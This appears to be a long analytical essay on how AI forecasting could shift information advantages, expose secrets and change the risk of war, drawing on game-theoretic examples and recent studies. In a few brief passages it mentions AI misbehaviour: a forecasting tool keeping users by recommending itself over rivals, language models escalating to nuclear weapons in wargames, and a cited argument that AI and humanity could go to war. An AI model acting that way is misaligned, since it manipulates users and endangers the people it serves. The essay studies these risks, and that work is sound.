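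On balance, the pessimists have the better evidence, since accurate public odds on elections and wars already exist and have produced little visible change. But unlike market odds, AI forecasts come with reasons and can address each person's own question. They seem most likely to change behaviour where people already lose something by being wrong, as a company does when its product fails. By contrast, a politician often loses nothing when a policy that voters like has disappointing results.

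### Keeping the skill to notice failure

Institutions that adopt AI forecasters may come to depend on them too much. In the newspaper column *AI isn't built for the black swan era of bad weather*, Gautam Mukunda argues that a model is most dangerous when it works well enough for an organisation to dismantle everything that could catch its mistakes. Weather services are starting to retire the expensive physics-based models that AI now matches or beats. Researchers at the University of Chicago trained an AI weather model on four decades of data with every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above removed. Given the conditions that preceded Category 5 storms, it always predicted a Category 2.

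Banks had a similar experience with Value at Risk, a measure of how much a portfolio could lose on all but its worst days. It worked well in normal markets and displaced older methods that relied on judgment. Then house prices fell in a way that had no precedent in the models' data, and Value at Risk kept producing reassuringly low estimates of losses during the financial crisis.

Mukunda goes too far when he treats all AI models as equally unable to handle cases outside their training data. A language model is trained on accounts of coups, plagues and bank runs in hundreds of countries and can reason about a case unlike any of them, whereas the weather model had no information about storms stronger than those in its training data. Experienced people miss unprecedented events too. But his point about institutions doesn't depend on AI being worse than people. Even an AI that forecasts better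 than people will sometimes fail, and staff who haven't made their own forecasts for ten years will find it harder to notice when it does.

An agency can also lose access to its AI system suddenly. In early 2026, after Anthropic refused to loosen its rules on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to phase out the company's products. Ellis didn't name Anthropic, but said the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI, and that it wants several suppliers. Having several would protect the CIA if one withdrew, though their systems could still make the same mistakes.

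An agency could maintain some human forecasting skill with fairly little staff time. Suppose its analysts forecast 200 questions a year without seeing the AI system's answers, spending a day on each. That would take about one person's working year. If the difference between the human and AI scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 per question, 200 questions would usually be enough to detect a gap of 0.02 in average Brier score. The analysts would stay in practice, and the agency would learn within a year if its system had become much worse than they were. The agency couldn't tell from ordinary questions how the analysts or the system would do in a crisis, so it would also need exercises in which the system gives a wrong answer and staff have to catch it.

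None of this works unless an agency knows where it has used AI. Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that Britain's Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to check AI-produced information. Without central records, the ministry would struggle to find out whether AI-assisted papers are wrong more often than the rest, or which other AI-assisted papers to recheck when one turns out to be wrong.

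## Who would gain an information advantage, and who would lose one?

Governments and large companies have long understood the world better than most citizens do, partly because they could pay people to study it. If good analysis costs a few dollars, that advantage could shrink. A local newspaper could work out who stands to gain from a port contract, and a small country could prepare for trade talks as thoroughly as its larger neighbour. But the advantage could also grow, because whoever has the most computing power, the best private data and AI models that nobody else can use might get further ahead of everyone else than any intelligence agency is today.

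People can become better informed and still fall further behind. Suppose a small country sells mining licences. Half of its sites are worth 100 and the rest are worth nothing. The government prices each site at what it expects the site to be worth, and a mining company buys only if it expects a profit. When the government has an AI tool, the tool's forecasts match the company's 80% of the time.

| | Company's forecast that a site is valuable | Government's forecast | Company's average gain per site |
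|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has AI | 75% or 25% | 50% | 12.5 |
| Only the government has AI | 75% or 25% | 65% or 35% | 8.0 |
| Both have AI | 90% or 10% | 74% or 26% | 12.8 |

When both sides have AI, the government forecasts almost as well as the company did without it, but loses slightly more than when neither side had AI. The gap between their forecasts matters whenever one side's gain is the other's loss. It matters much less to a town planning for floods, which benefits from a better forecast even if someone else has a more accurate one.

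### The case for giving everyone the tools

Forethought wants good analysis to spread as widely as possible. Besides its scenario simulator, it proposes a forecasting tool that works like a search engine, turning a vague question into precise ones and giving a probability for each. It also suggests automating open-source intelligence, the study of public material such as financial disclosures, company structures and past statements. Someone reading about a minister's announcement could click on it and see what the minister might gain. Journalists and private analysts already do this work, but it takes so long that most news coverage doesn't include it. This gives large organisations and intelligence agencies an advantage.

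The benefit should grow as more people use such tools. One reader who spots a misleading claim can do little about it, but politicians may avoid making such claims if they expect most readers to spot them.

Forethought admits that the tools could help people with bad aims at least as much as everyone else. If forecasts keep improving with more computing power, those who can afford the best forecasts could use them to outmanoeuvre or manipulate others. Forethought guesses that the tools would still do more good than harm, especially if many people have them, but it calls this a judgement worth revisiting. It also expects the main users at first to be governments, companies and other organisations, because the tools take time and money to use well. The public would benefit mostly indirectly, for example from better-informed news articles.

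Two years ago, AI models were too weak for many of these tools. They are now good enough for several, according to Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, but nobody has done the work of building them. As AI takes over more software development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build these tools quickly, and the hard part will be getting people to trust the right ones. A mediocre tool that arrives early could attract many users and keep them by recommending itself over its rivals, a problem Forethought calls trust lock-in.

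Forecasting tools may avoid the worst of this, because anyone can check their record. But a record doesn't guarantee that people will use them, as the US intelligence agencies' prediction market showed. Forethought thinks a new tool also needs an advocate inside each organisation who is willing to stake their reputation on it.

### How much accuracy can money buy?

The simplest way to spend more on a forecast is to run the same system more times and average the results. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, ten runs of GPT-5.1 with a search tool scored 0.1417, compared with 0.1517 for one run. The expected Brier score for *n* runs is

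limit + (variance between runs ÷ *n*),

so these two scores imply a limit of about 0.1406. A hundred runs would score about 0.1407, and a million could do hardly any better. Someone who can afford ten runs therefore gets nine-tenths of everything repetition can offer. Alur and colleagues also found that the gains shrank after a handful of runs. In the GPT-5.1 test, making related forecasts consistent with one another improved the score more than the extra runs did, and a poorer rival can copy a published method.

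Bigger or newer models don't always forecast better either. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on Polymarket questions, giving them only the question text. On about 1,500 questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for always giving the base rate. The newer Claude models did no better than the older ones, even though some of the answers came out before the newer models' training ended. A large Qwen model beat a small one by 0.024. But the models couldn't do research in this test, and that may be where newer models have improved most. Claude Opus 4.6 scored worst of the four Claude models, yet it came first when FutureSearch let models do their own research.

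A rich government might be no better than a newspaper at forecasting any one coup, but it could afford to watch many more countries, companies and officials.

### What private data adds

A single private fact can improve a forecast far more than extra computing power. In the example of the unpaid army, one such fact improved the best possible Brier score by 0.09, compared with an improvement of 0.01 from running GPT-5.1 ten times instead of once.

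That example is invented, and there seems to be no published test of the same AI forecaster with and without a government's secret files. Forethought lists private information among the main obstacles to its open-source intelligence tool, because people often most need such analysis when others are hiding the most. The tool could also make this worse by giving organisations more reason to choose carefully what they reveal. Forethought still thinks the tool would help overall, because analysts could get much more out of public information, but it isn't confident.

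Cheap AI analysis will probably narrow the information gap between governments and citizens most on questions that public records can answer, such as who owns a company or whether a budget adds up. But a government with good spies may gain more from AI than its citizens do in working out what a president plans to do next week.

### Models that outsiders can't use

AI companies use their best models before anyone else can. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, as saying that the model Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. He said it had raised productivity so much that his team brought some plans forward by six months. His remarks also promote Astra, and they concern software development rather than forecasting.

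The gap may now be larger. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Employees are debating whether to keep future models inside the companies, and some people suggest letting outsiders use only products built on them. A newspaper might then be able to buy forecasts from the best model, but it couldn't examine the model, and the company would see every question the newspaper asked.

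Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects AI companies to wait longer before releasing new models. Releasing a model requires safeguards, legal work and extra training for tasks that don't help the company build its next model, and it may provoke a public backlash. A company that expects to make a fortune by reaching superintelligence first also has less reason to care about this year's sales. Patel adds that when progress speeds up, the same delay creates a larger gap in ability between internal and public models.

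On ForecastBench, the leading models were improving by about 0.016 a year in October 2025. At that pace, a six-month head start gives an advantage of 0.008, slightly less than the gain from running GPT-5.1 ten times. At twice that pace, the advantage would be 0.016. A sudden jump in ability could make it much larger, but nobody outside the companies has measured how well their internal models forecast politics.

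Models that anyone can download could reduce AI companies' information advantage. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other multi-step tasks that made Anthropic's revenue rise sharply. If that holds for forecasting too, a company will struggle to keep an advantage over the public with any model it has released, though it could still keep one with unreleased models.

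### When rivals watch what you do

People reveal what they know when they act on it. Suppose a government with an excellent secret forecaster evacuates its embassy before 90% of coups, and in 5% of cases when no coup is coming. A rival who thinks there is a 5% chance of a coup and sees the evacuation should raise that estimate to 49%. The rival gets much of the benefit of the forecaster without owning one. The government could hide what it knows by sometimes evacuating when it expects no coup, or by staying when it expects one, but needless evacuations waste money and disrupt the embassy's work, and staying puts its staff in danger.

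The mining company's purchases also reveal its forecasts. When neither side has AI, the company buys only the sites to which it gives a 75% chance. A government that realises this can ask 75 for every site instead of 50, which eliminates the company's expected profit. To do this, the government needs only a fair idea of how good the company's forecaster is, not a better one of its own. If it overestimates the company's forecaster and asks 90, it sells nothing.

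Traders, including Preseen's founder on Kalshi, have already seen such an advantage fade. Forethought worries that the actor with the best tools could use them to win money or power, then use those gains to stay ahead. Competition seems likely to weaken that loop in public markets, where every purchase moves the price. It would have less effect where rivals can't see the action, or where acting once is enough. For example, if a company quietly bought all the good sites in one week, what the government learned afterwards would make little difference to it.

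### Will secrets last?

Actors that depend on secrets may have the most to lose. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, draws on interviews with senior national security figures, mostly American. It lists the technical uncertainties that matter most for relations between countries, without predicting what AI will be able to do by when. It examines three of them closely: whether AI will greatly speed up military science, whether more computing power will make a country more powerful, and whether secrets will come out sooner.

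An AI system may be able to infer a secret from information that nobody protects. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a country is building a hidden missile base in a certain valley, and five small clues become public, such as a road-widening contract and an advertisement for welders with security clearance. The officials who released each clue were right that it revealed very little by itself. But if each clue is twice as likely when there is a base as when there isn't, and the clues are independent, together they multiply the odds by 32 and raise the chance to 63%. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told Pruet and colleagues that enemies could find American forces "because we have patterns in the way we do operations".

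Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets from technological ones. Social secrets are facts about people, such as what ministers said to one another about a war plan. They stay secret because of security measures and because people are hard to predict. Technological secrets are facts about the physical world or mathematics, such as a weapon design or an algorithm. A clever enough person or AI could discover these independently. For example, the British intelligence agency GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, and kept it private for years before it appeared in the open literature.

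Pruet and colleagues think that, in an extreme case, AI might approximate what ministers said in private without any spying or leaks. Their evidence falls far short of showing this. It includes a model that predicts human behaviour in psychology experiments and studies that identified people from supposedly anonymous data. Social secrets can also remain hidden despite intense public interest, as the cardinals' intentions did before they elected Pope Leo.

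Technological secrets are probably more vulnerable, because whoever rediscovers one can often check that it works. They can run a code-breaking algorithm to see whether it breaks the code, but they can't test a guess about a cabinet meeting this way. In February, Pruet and colleagues still called it an open question whether AI could make surprising discoveries of its own. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis and solved many other mathematical problems, so mathematical secrets now look especially exposed. A weapon design is safer, since building the weapon also takes materials, factories and tests.

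AI could expose old secrets as well as new ones. The US protects some information for 50 or 75 years, and designs for weapons of mass destruction indefinitely. An adversary can collect encrypted messages today and wait for a way to read them. Three NATO countries and Russia rely on keeping their submarines' locations secret. Pruet and colleagues point out that if AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, the decade to 2040 would bring a century of progress. Companies could lose secrets too, and patents may protect inventions less well if AI makes them easy to copy or work around.

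AI could also create secrets that are harder to uncover. A discovery made inside a small data centre may leave almost nothing for a rival's satellites or spies to notice. A country could therefore have its old secrets exposed while finding it harder to learn what others are doing.

### Seeing more moves ahead

Some plans look good for the first few steps and then fail. Suppose an army moves its supply depots to a new port and saves money for three steps. At the fourth, a rival closes the strait that leads to the port, and the army has already dismantled its old depots. A planner would have to look at least four steps ahead to see the danger.

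Pruet and colleagues argue that a side that can plan more moves ahead than its opponent can set traps the opponent cannot see. They define planning depth as how many decisions ahead a system can reliably judge consequences, given limited time, limited computing power and imperfect information. A small increase in depth may change nothing, or it may suddenly open up many new options if it takes the system past the depth at which common traps lie. More computing power could therefore bring jumps in advantage rather than steady gains.

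In a simple search with ten plausible replies at each step, looking one step further takes ten times the computing power. A country with a thousand times as much computing power as its rival can therefore look only three steps further. Those extra steps are useful only if something important happens in them.

A trap can be worth setting even if it usually fails. If the side setting it gains 20 when the opponent falls for it and loses 2 when he doesn't, it comes out ahead on average whenever the chance of success is above 2 ÷ 22, or about 9%. Pruet and colleagues expect AI to make such traps easier to set, even for governments that don't want a conflict to escalate.

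They don't test how deeply AI systems can plan in politics, where uncertainty may limit planning more than computing power does. If a planner predicts each reply correctly 80% of the time, a seven-step plan unfolds as expected only 21% of the time, however many moves the planner can examine. Planning many steps ahead probably matters most in areas with fairly stable rules, such as transport and supplies. An army can also protect itself against traps it can't see by keeping its decisions reversible. For example, if it keeps the old depots for a year, it can go back to them when the strait closes.

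A country's total computing power may also be a poor guide to its advantage. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how much AI output of a given quality a country can sustain, and how long it would take to redirect its computing power to a national purpose in an emergency. A country with fewer data centres could have the advantage in a short crisis if its government could use them within hours while its rival's government needed months. Armies and ministries would still have to know how to use the AI output, and many of the people interviewed thought adoption would be decisive.

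### Power over the people being predicted

Citizens and ministers can both use AI to predict what the other will do, but ministers also have tax, police and health records to work with. In *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, Tumin and Edelmann (2025) argue that this use of AI creates a new form of power. Political theorists have described power as winning contested decisions, controlling which issues come up for decision, and shaping what people want. Pre-emptive power means predicting what is likely to happen and changing it before anyone makes a visible choice.

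The crucial step is connecting the forecast to an action. Officials who read that a district will probably protest on Saturday still have to decide what to do. But if the forecast automatically cancels the district's trains, there is no decision for anyone to oppose. The organisers may never learn why the trains stopped, and nobody can find out whether the forecast was right. Tumin and Edelmann therefore want to know who chose the system's goal, its data and the threshold at which it acts, who can override it, and who is responsible for its mistakes.

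The paper is conceptual and contains no measurements. Governments closed roads ahead of protests long before AI, and acting early can be good, as when a hospital first treats the patients most at risk. But its questions are useful because automatic systems make it easy to exercise power unnoticed.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz worries most about predictions that create the outcome they describe. *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), a podcast conversation about her book of the same name, discusses software that screens job applicants. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a good candidate half the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about 0.1%. If they all use the same system, the chance is 50%. She then stays unemployed, and the company that sells the system can count its rejection of her as a correct prediction.

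Accuracy alone can't show whether a predictor has insight into people or control over them, as Véliz points out in *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*. An employer could check which it has by hiring a few rejected applicants at random and seeing how they do. But Véliz overstates the case when she says that predictions about people become more accurate because someone is determining what they do. Superforecasters have predicted elections and resignations without controlling them, and a party can hold a safe seat simply because voters like it.

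Véliz would allow predictions about populations, for example in public health, but not using predictions about individuals to decide who gets a job, a grant or a prison sentence. She notes that ancient Rome banned predicting a person's death because the person often ended up murdered. She also says that there is no liability or regulation today, but some rules do exist, such as the EU's ban on predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of them. Her limits seem compatible with political forecasting, even though it is often about individuals, because a citizen who predicts that a president will resign isn't denying him an opportunity.

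### What the weaker side can do

Véliz recommends preparing for many futures instead of trying to predict the right one. A country with six months of grain in store has less need to know whether its supplier will impose an embargo, and the supplier gains less from knowing. But storing grain costs money every year, so a country that can't afford good forecasts may not be able to afford reserves either.

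She also advises people to treat predictions as "invitations for defiance". Before their 1971 boxing match, Muhammad Ali tried to intimidate Joe Frazier by predicting that Frazier would be no contest for him, but Frazier fought harder than ever and won. The advice is good when a prediction is really a threat or a sales pitch, such as a technology executive's claim that everyone will soon use his product, but bad when the prediction is an honest warning, such as a flood forecast.

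The weaker side can make predictions too. Véliz tells the story of an astrologer whom King Louis XI of France planned to kill. Asked how long he would live, the astrologer said he would die three days before the king, and the king let him live.

Public rules could limit how far ahead anyone gets. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help build a better one. Patel would also require the company to make the model available to the public for at least 90 days first. Critics say that some models are too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a company that can't trust a model with the public should trust it even less to build its successor. Under his rule, a company could still use an unreleased model to trade shares or forecast elections, but not to build its next model.

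Forethought suggests that organisations with little money but good incentives test other people's tools instead of building their own, since testing is cheaper. It also wants tools whose workings outsiders can inspect, so that evidence can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) adds that AI companies, governments and opposition parties may need powerful tools at about the same time, so that each can check the others. An opposition party with the same AI model as the government would still lack the government's files, so it would also need access to more official records.

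## Would better forecasts make war less likely?

Better forecasts should make war less likely if countries fight mainly because they misjudge one another. War is destructive, so two governments that could both foresee its result would do better to agree on a similar settlement without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two main reasons why rational leaders may fail to do this. Leaders may have private information about their strength or willingness to fight, and reasons to bluff about it. Or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal that both prefer to war. Better forecasts could help with the first problem but make the second worse.

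### A settlement both sides would prefer

Suppose countries A and B both claim territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war, whoever wins. If both think A has a 60% chance of winning, war is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting.

Now suppose A puts its chance at 75%, while B thinks A has only a 50% chance. A wants at least 65. B expects 40 from a war, so it will offer at most 60, and no deal is possible. In this simple model, a deal exists as long as

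A's estimate of its chance − B's estimate of A's chance < (A's cost + B's cost) ÷ value of the prize.

Here the estimates differ by 25 points, which is more than the limit of 20. If both sides trust a forecaster who says 60%, they can again agree on anything from 50 to 70. They can still agree if each moves only halfway towards 60%, because A then wants at least 57.5 and B will offer up to 65. Even a mistaken forecast would work if both believed it. At 40%, for example, they could settle on anything from 30 to 50. A moderately good forecaster that both sides trust could therefore do more to prevent war than an excellent one that only one side trusts.

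AI may also change the cost of war. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, points out that machines can replace soldiers in the most dangerous roles, which lowers the cost of fighting and narrows the range of deals both sides would accept. If war cost each side only 3, a disagreement of just over six points would rule out a settlement. Lindsay doubts that the cost will fall that far, since drones in Ukraine have contributed to a long war of attrition. He thinks the overall effect is impossible to predict, because AI can change military power, costs, demands and uncertainty at once.

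### Misjudged strength in past wars

The historian Geoffrey Blainey, whom Fearon quotes, thought that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 fits this well. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, so they made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff gave his side about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. If the Russians put their own chance at 90%, the two estimates added up to 140%, and a deal would have been possible only if the two sides' combined losses from fighting were worth more than 40% of what was at stake.

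In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning because Russia had a reason to say this even if it was bluffing. *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* (Debs, 2020) notes that when Russia ordered general mobilisation, its French allies and German enemies both celebrated. This is puzzling if both sides were rational, because an enemy's eagerness to fight should make a country less confident of winning.

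Fearon argues that rational leaders can disagree about their chances of winning only if they have different information. When leaders have the same information and still disagree, he attributes the disagreement to patriotism or the difficulty of the analysis, and leaves these cases out of his theory. But AI forecasters seem best placed to help with these cases. If two general staffs study the same armies and both expect to win, better analysis could correct at least one of them. It can do much less when they disagree because one side has private information, such as knowledge of a secret weapon. It also would not deter a leader who expects to benefit personally from a war that his country loses, another case Fearon sets aside.

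Famous wars are weak evidence for this theory, because they leave out crises in which both sides were overconfident but settled anyway. Statistical studies can include those crises. *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) examined pairs of countries from 1950 to 2010 and found that they were significantly less likely to have a military dispute with many deaths if either country had spy satellites. The effect was strongest if both did. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) argues that satellites ended the shortage of intelligence that both superpowers faced early in the Cold War.

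Early and Gartzke took account of power, distance, alliances and rivalries. But few countries had such satellites, and many of those also had nuclear weapons, so it is hard to be sure that the satellites kept the peace. This is also only indirect evidence about forecasts, because satellites can show where tanks are but can't predict who would win a war.

Research on how uncertainty affects the risk of war is mixed. Chicago Policy Review describes one study that links differing estimates of an opponent's power to a higher risk of war, and another that finds war less likely when its outcome is uncertain. Both findings could be true, since a government that doesn't know who would win may be cautious, and a confident forecast could remove that caution.

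### Better informed and bolder

Even if both sides agree on who would win, A may not know how much B wants to avoid fighting. Suppose they are disputing something worth 100, and A makes a single demand that B can either accept or fight. Both give A a 60% chance of winning, but war would do B either 10 or 30 worth of damage, and A doesn't know which. B would let A have up to 70 if the damage would be 10, and up to 90 if it would be 30.

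If A thinks there is a 40% chance that B's cost is 30, demanding 90 brings A 66 on average (0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50). A does better by demanding 70, which B will always accept. The table shows what happens as A's forecasts of B's cost improve.

| What A's forecaster can tell | A's demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 40% chance of the higher cost in every case | 70 | 0% |
| 60% in half the cases, 20% in the rest | 90 in half the cases, 70 in the rest | 20% |
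| B's exact cost | 90 or 70, whichever B will accept | 0% |

The second forecaster makes A richer on average but war more likely, because A now sometimes thinks a bigger demand is worth the risk. If A had started at 60%, it would already have been demanding 90 and taking a 40% risk of war, so better forecasts would probably have reduced the danger. The risk of war can therefore rise at some point as forecasts improve from poor to perfect.

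This result rests on theory alone, but Pruet and colleagues also warn that better knowledge can encourage adventurism by making leaders confident of victory. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that in some games, a side with a well-informed AI adviser does worse than it would with no adviser. The side could avoid this loss if the adviser committed in advance to revealing nothing. But unless that commitment is binding, nobody can rely on it, because the adviser has an incentive to speak once it knows the facts.

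### Getting both sides to believe one forecast

Japan had much better intelligence than Russia in 1904, but it couldn't use it to get a better deal. Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and proving them would have meant revealing how Japan planned to win. A government whose AI system gives it a 75% chance of victory because of a secret weapon would have the same problem. If it announces the figure without the evidence, its rival will assume that the government would have claimed this whether or not it was true. Governments can make their claims more believable by doing something expensive, such as mobilising troops, but that can make war more likely.

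In an article for the Lowy Institute, Early and Gartzke argue that a country whose spies find a weakness in an enemy's defences is tempted to save the secret for an attack, because revealing it would let the enemy fix it. They contrast this with satellites, which watch openly, so a country that knows its rivals are watching can't expect to surprise them. A cheap forecast based on public information is more like a satellite, and a forecast based on stolen files is more like a spy. If Early and Gartzke are right, forecasts that anyone can reproduce should do the most to prevent war.

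Two rivals could agree on a forecasting system, a set of documents and a question before a dispute becomes urgent. Each could then run its own copy, so neither would have to trust the other's computers. They might still suspect the system of bias, and *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) shows why. Yang gave four AI agents 843 invented records of past conflicts, expert assessments and simulations, and asked whether an attacker had more than a 50% chance of decisive success. The true chance was always 58%. The agents were most likely to say yes when Yang called the countries Turkey and Cyprus, less likely when he left them unnamed, and least likely when he called them China and Taiwan. Their answers followed their prior beliefs about which attack would succeed.

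As Yang says, using prior beliefs isn't always a mistake, since an analyst who knows something about Taiwan may do better than one who doesn't. But the governments of Taiwan and China might both want to know how much of a forecast came from the agreed documents. They could run the system with and without the countries' names and discuss any difference between the forecasts.

States may not agree on one system. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, an essay that grew out of a Stanford summer research project, suggests they might instead run separate national services and keep believing conflicting forecasts. Conflicting forecasts need not prevent a deal, and in the first example they could differ by almost 20 points without ruling one out. The essay's more serious concern is that states will create new secrets to defeat better prediction, for example by arming in unpredictable ways. It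 therefore predicts that better forecasts would reduce wars between strong and weak countries but make little difference between great powers.

A mediator could help when each side has secrets, though this is only an idea for now. Each side would give its confidential files to a neutral third party, whose system would return a single forecast or a proposed split. But if the mediator proposed the middle of the bargaining range, A would gain 10 for every ten percentage points it added to its apparent chance of winning, so the mediator would need inspectors to check the files. The forecast could also give secrets away. If public information implies that A has a 50% chance and the mediator says 65%, B learns that A is hiding something important. So this method probably works better when the sides disagree about how to interpret known forces than when forces are hidden.

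Mediators also have to decide which outcomes to forecast and who sees the results. United Nations University's *Preventing War Requires Smarter Tools and Stronger Governance* (2026) supports using AI to find patterns in conflict, but warns that "prediction is never neutral" in conflict prevention.

### Forecasts of decline

A forecast that everyone trusts can cause a war if it shows that one side is about to become much weaker. Suppose A and B will divide a prize of 100 now and another in ten years, and a war now would settle both. B has a 70% chance of winning a war today but will have only a 10% chance in ten years.

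War now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to B. If B waits, A can offer it at most the whole first prize today, worth 100. In ten years, B would have only a 10% chance of winning a war that costs it 10, so a war over the second prize would gain B nothing, and A could take the whole prize without a fight. B therefore does better to attack now. Both sides would prefer an agreement that gave B 70 each time, since B would get 140 in total instead of 130 and A would get 60 instead of 50. But once A was strong, it would have an incentive to break that agreement, and nobody could stop it.

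This is a preventive war caused by a commitment problem, since neither side is bluffing and both forecast correctly. Uncertainty could even have prevented it. If B thought there was only a 40% chance of A growing stronger, and that A would otherwise stay at 30%, B could expect 100 + 0.6 × 60 = 136 from waiting. B would go to war if a forecaster raised that 40% above 50%, but a forecaster that lowered an exaggerated 60% to 40% would prevent a war.

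There is some evidence that this happens in practice. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) estimated countries' future strength and found that when a country's expected chance of winning future wars rose, other countries became more likely to attack it. In *Preventive Wars* (2022), Abbink, Dong and Huang had people bargain in a laboratory game in which one player's chance of winning a fight grew. Fights were less common when the shift was smaller, when the rising player could commit to an offer, and when the players could talk.

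*War as a Commitment Problem* argues that private information is also a poor explanation for long wars. Fighting tends to show who is stronger, so wars caused only by ignorance should end fairly soon. If so, better forecasts may do more to prevent wars than to end them.

Openness can also make preventive war less likely. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large shifts in power come from military programmes that governments choose to start. In their model, if rivals can see such a programme, the threat of attack deters a government from starting it, and peace holds. Hidden programmes are more dangerous, because rivals may attack on suspicion. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* adds that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit a country that isn't arming. The mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons in 2002 shows the value of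 a forecaster that could tell real programmes from imaginary ones. But openness helps less when a country is rising through ordinary economic growth, which it won't give up to reassure a rival.

*AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* suggests that AI could also make agreements cheaper to monitor, so rivals could make short-term agreements and renegotiate them often. But monitoring helps only if a country would lose something by breaking an agreement.

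### The race to build powerful AI

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI as a source of military power. If other countries feared that AI would soon give the United States overwhelming power, they might attack first, even if that power turned out to be impossible to achieve. American promises of restraint would be hard to believe, because penalties for breaking them that seem large today might mean little to a country that powerful, and its leaders or their aims could change.

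Patell and Guest think it is more feasible to reassure rivals who are unsure what AI will make possible and what America intends. More accurate forecasts could remove that uncertainty. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* similarly argues that if one side became confident of winning, the other might respond with extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones. It recommends inspections that confirm limits on weapons without revealing sensitive details.

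The speed of AI progress also affects the risk of war. Pruet and colleagues compare a world in which AI's benefits grow gradually with one in which they arrive abruptly. In the first, a country that is behind has little reason to attack, but in the second it may fear that waiting would leave it worse off than a war would. A credible forecast could therefore calm or alarm a rival, depending on whether it predicts gradual progress or a sudden jump.

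*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* says that shared knowledge of AI capabilities would probably reduce the risk of war on balance, but that learning more could also frighten a rival. Satellite pictures can show how large a data centre is, but not what its computers are running. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly over one another's territory to check on military activities, as a precedent for more visibility. Nobody has tested these arguments about AI. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is.

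The bargaining model can also describe a conflict between AI and people. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that both of Fearon's problems would be especially likely in such a conflict, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and can increase suddenly.

### Striking first

Better knowledge of an enemy's forces can make a surprise attack more tempting. In the earlier example, two sides can fight over a single prize of 100, at a cost of 10 each. If A has a 75% chance of winning when it strikes first and a 45% chance when B does, A can expect 65 from attacking first and won't accept less. B can expect 45 from attacking first, so it won't let A have more than 55. Both would prefer a fair split to war, but neither could safely accept one. In Fearon's model, this happens whenever the advantage of striking first (here 30 points) is greater than the two sides' combined costs (20).

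AI could increase that advantage by finding weapons that a country protects by hiding them, such as nuclear-armed submarines. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* argues that this is unlikely to lead to many attacks, because a government can't check predicted locations without risking nuclear war, and its enemy can build more weapons. Destroying every weapon would also be difficult. If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 40 nuclear launchers, and the chances are independent, it has only about a 13% chance of destroying them all. Even with a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one survives.

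A country that fears such an attack may still react dangerously, for instance by preparing to launch its missiles as soon as it gets a warning. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages rarely cause wars by themselves. European governments, for example, had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914. But first-strike advantages leave less room for a deal, which makes other mistakes more dangerous. Open monitoring can reduce these advantages by making surprise attacks harder, as long as it doesn't also reveal exactly where the last-resort weapons are.

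### Less time for diplomacy

Experts told Pruet and colleagues that AI could give leaders less time to decide. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a collection of research on AI's growing role in decisions to go to war.

Two accurate forecasters could make a crisis worse by reacting to each other. Suppose governments A and B both start with a 20% forecast of war and mobilise if it passes 30%. A false report raises A's forecast to 35%, so A mobilises. If B considers mobilisation three times as likely when war is coming as when it isn't, B's forecast rises to 43%, and B mobilises too. A applies the same rule to B's mobilisation and reaches 62%. Both governments have used Bayes' rule correctly, but their reactions have turned one false report into a serious crisis. In 1914 such steps took days, but automatic systems could complete them in minutes. There is no historical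 record of such a crisis, and the wargames in which language models escalated to nuclear weapons are a poor guide to how governments would behave.

Governments can use faster analysis to gain time rather than to act faster. If a system warns of war a week earlier, diplomats have an extra week to try to prevent it. Fearon suggests that Britain's foreign secretary may not have realised until July 29, 1914, that Germany needed a stronger warning, and by then Austria and Germany found it harder to back down. An earlier forecast that Germany was misjudging Britain might have helped.

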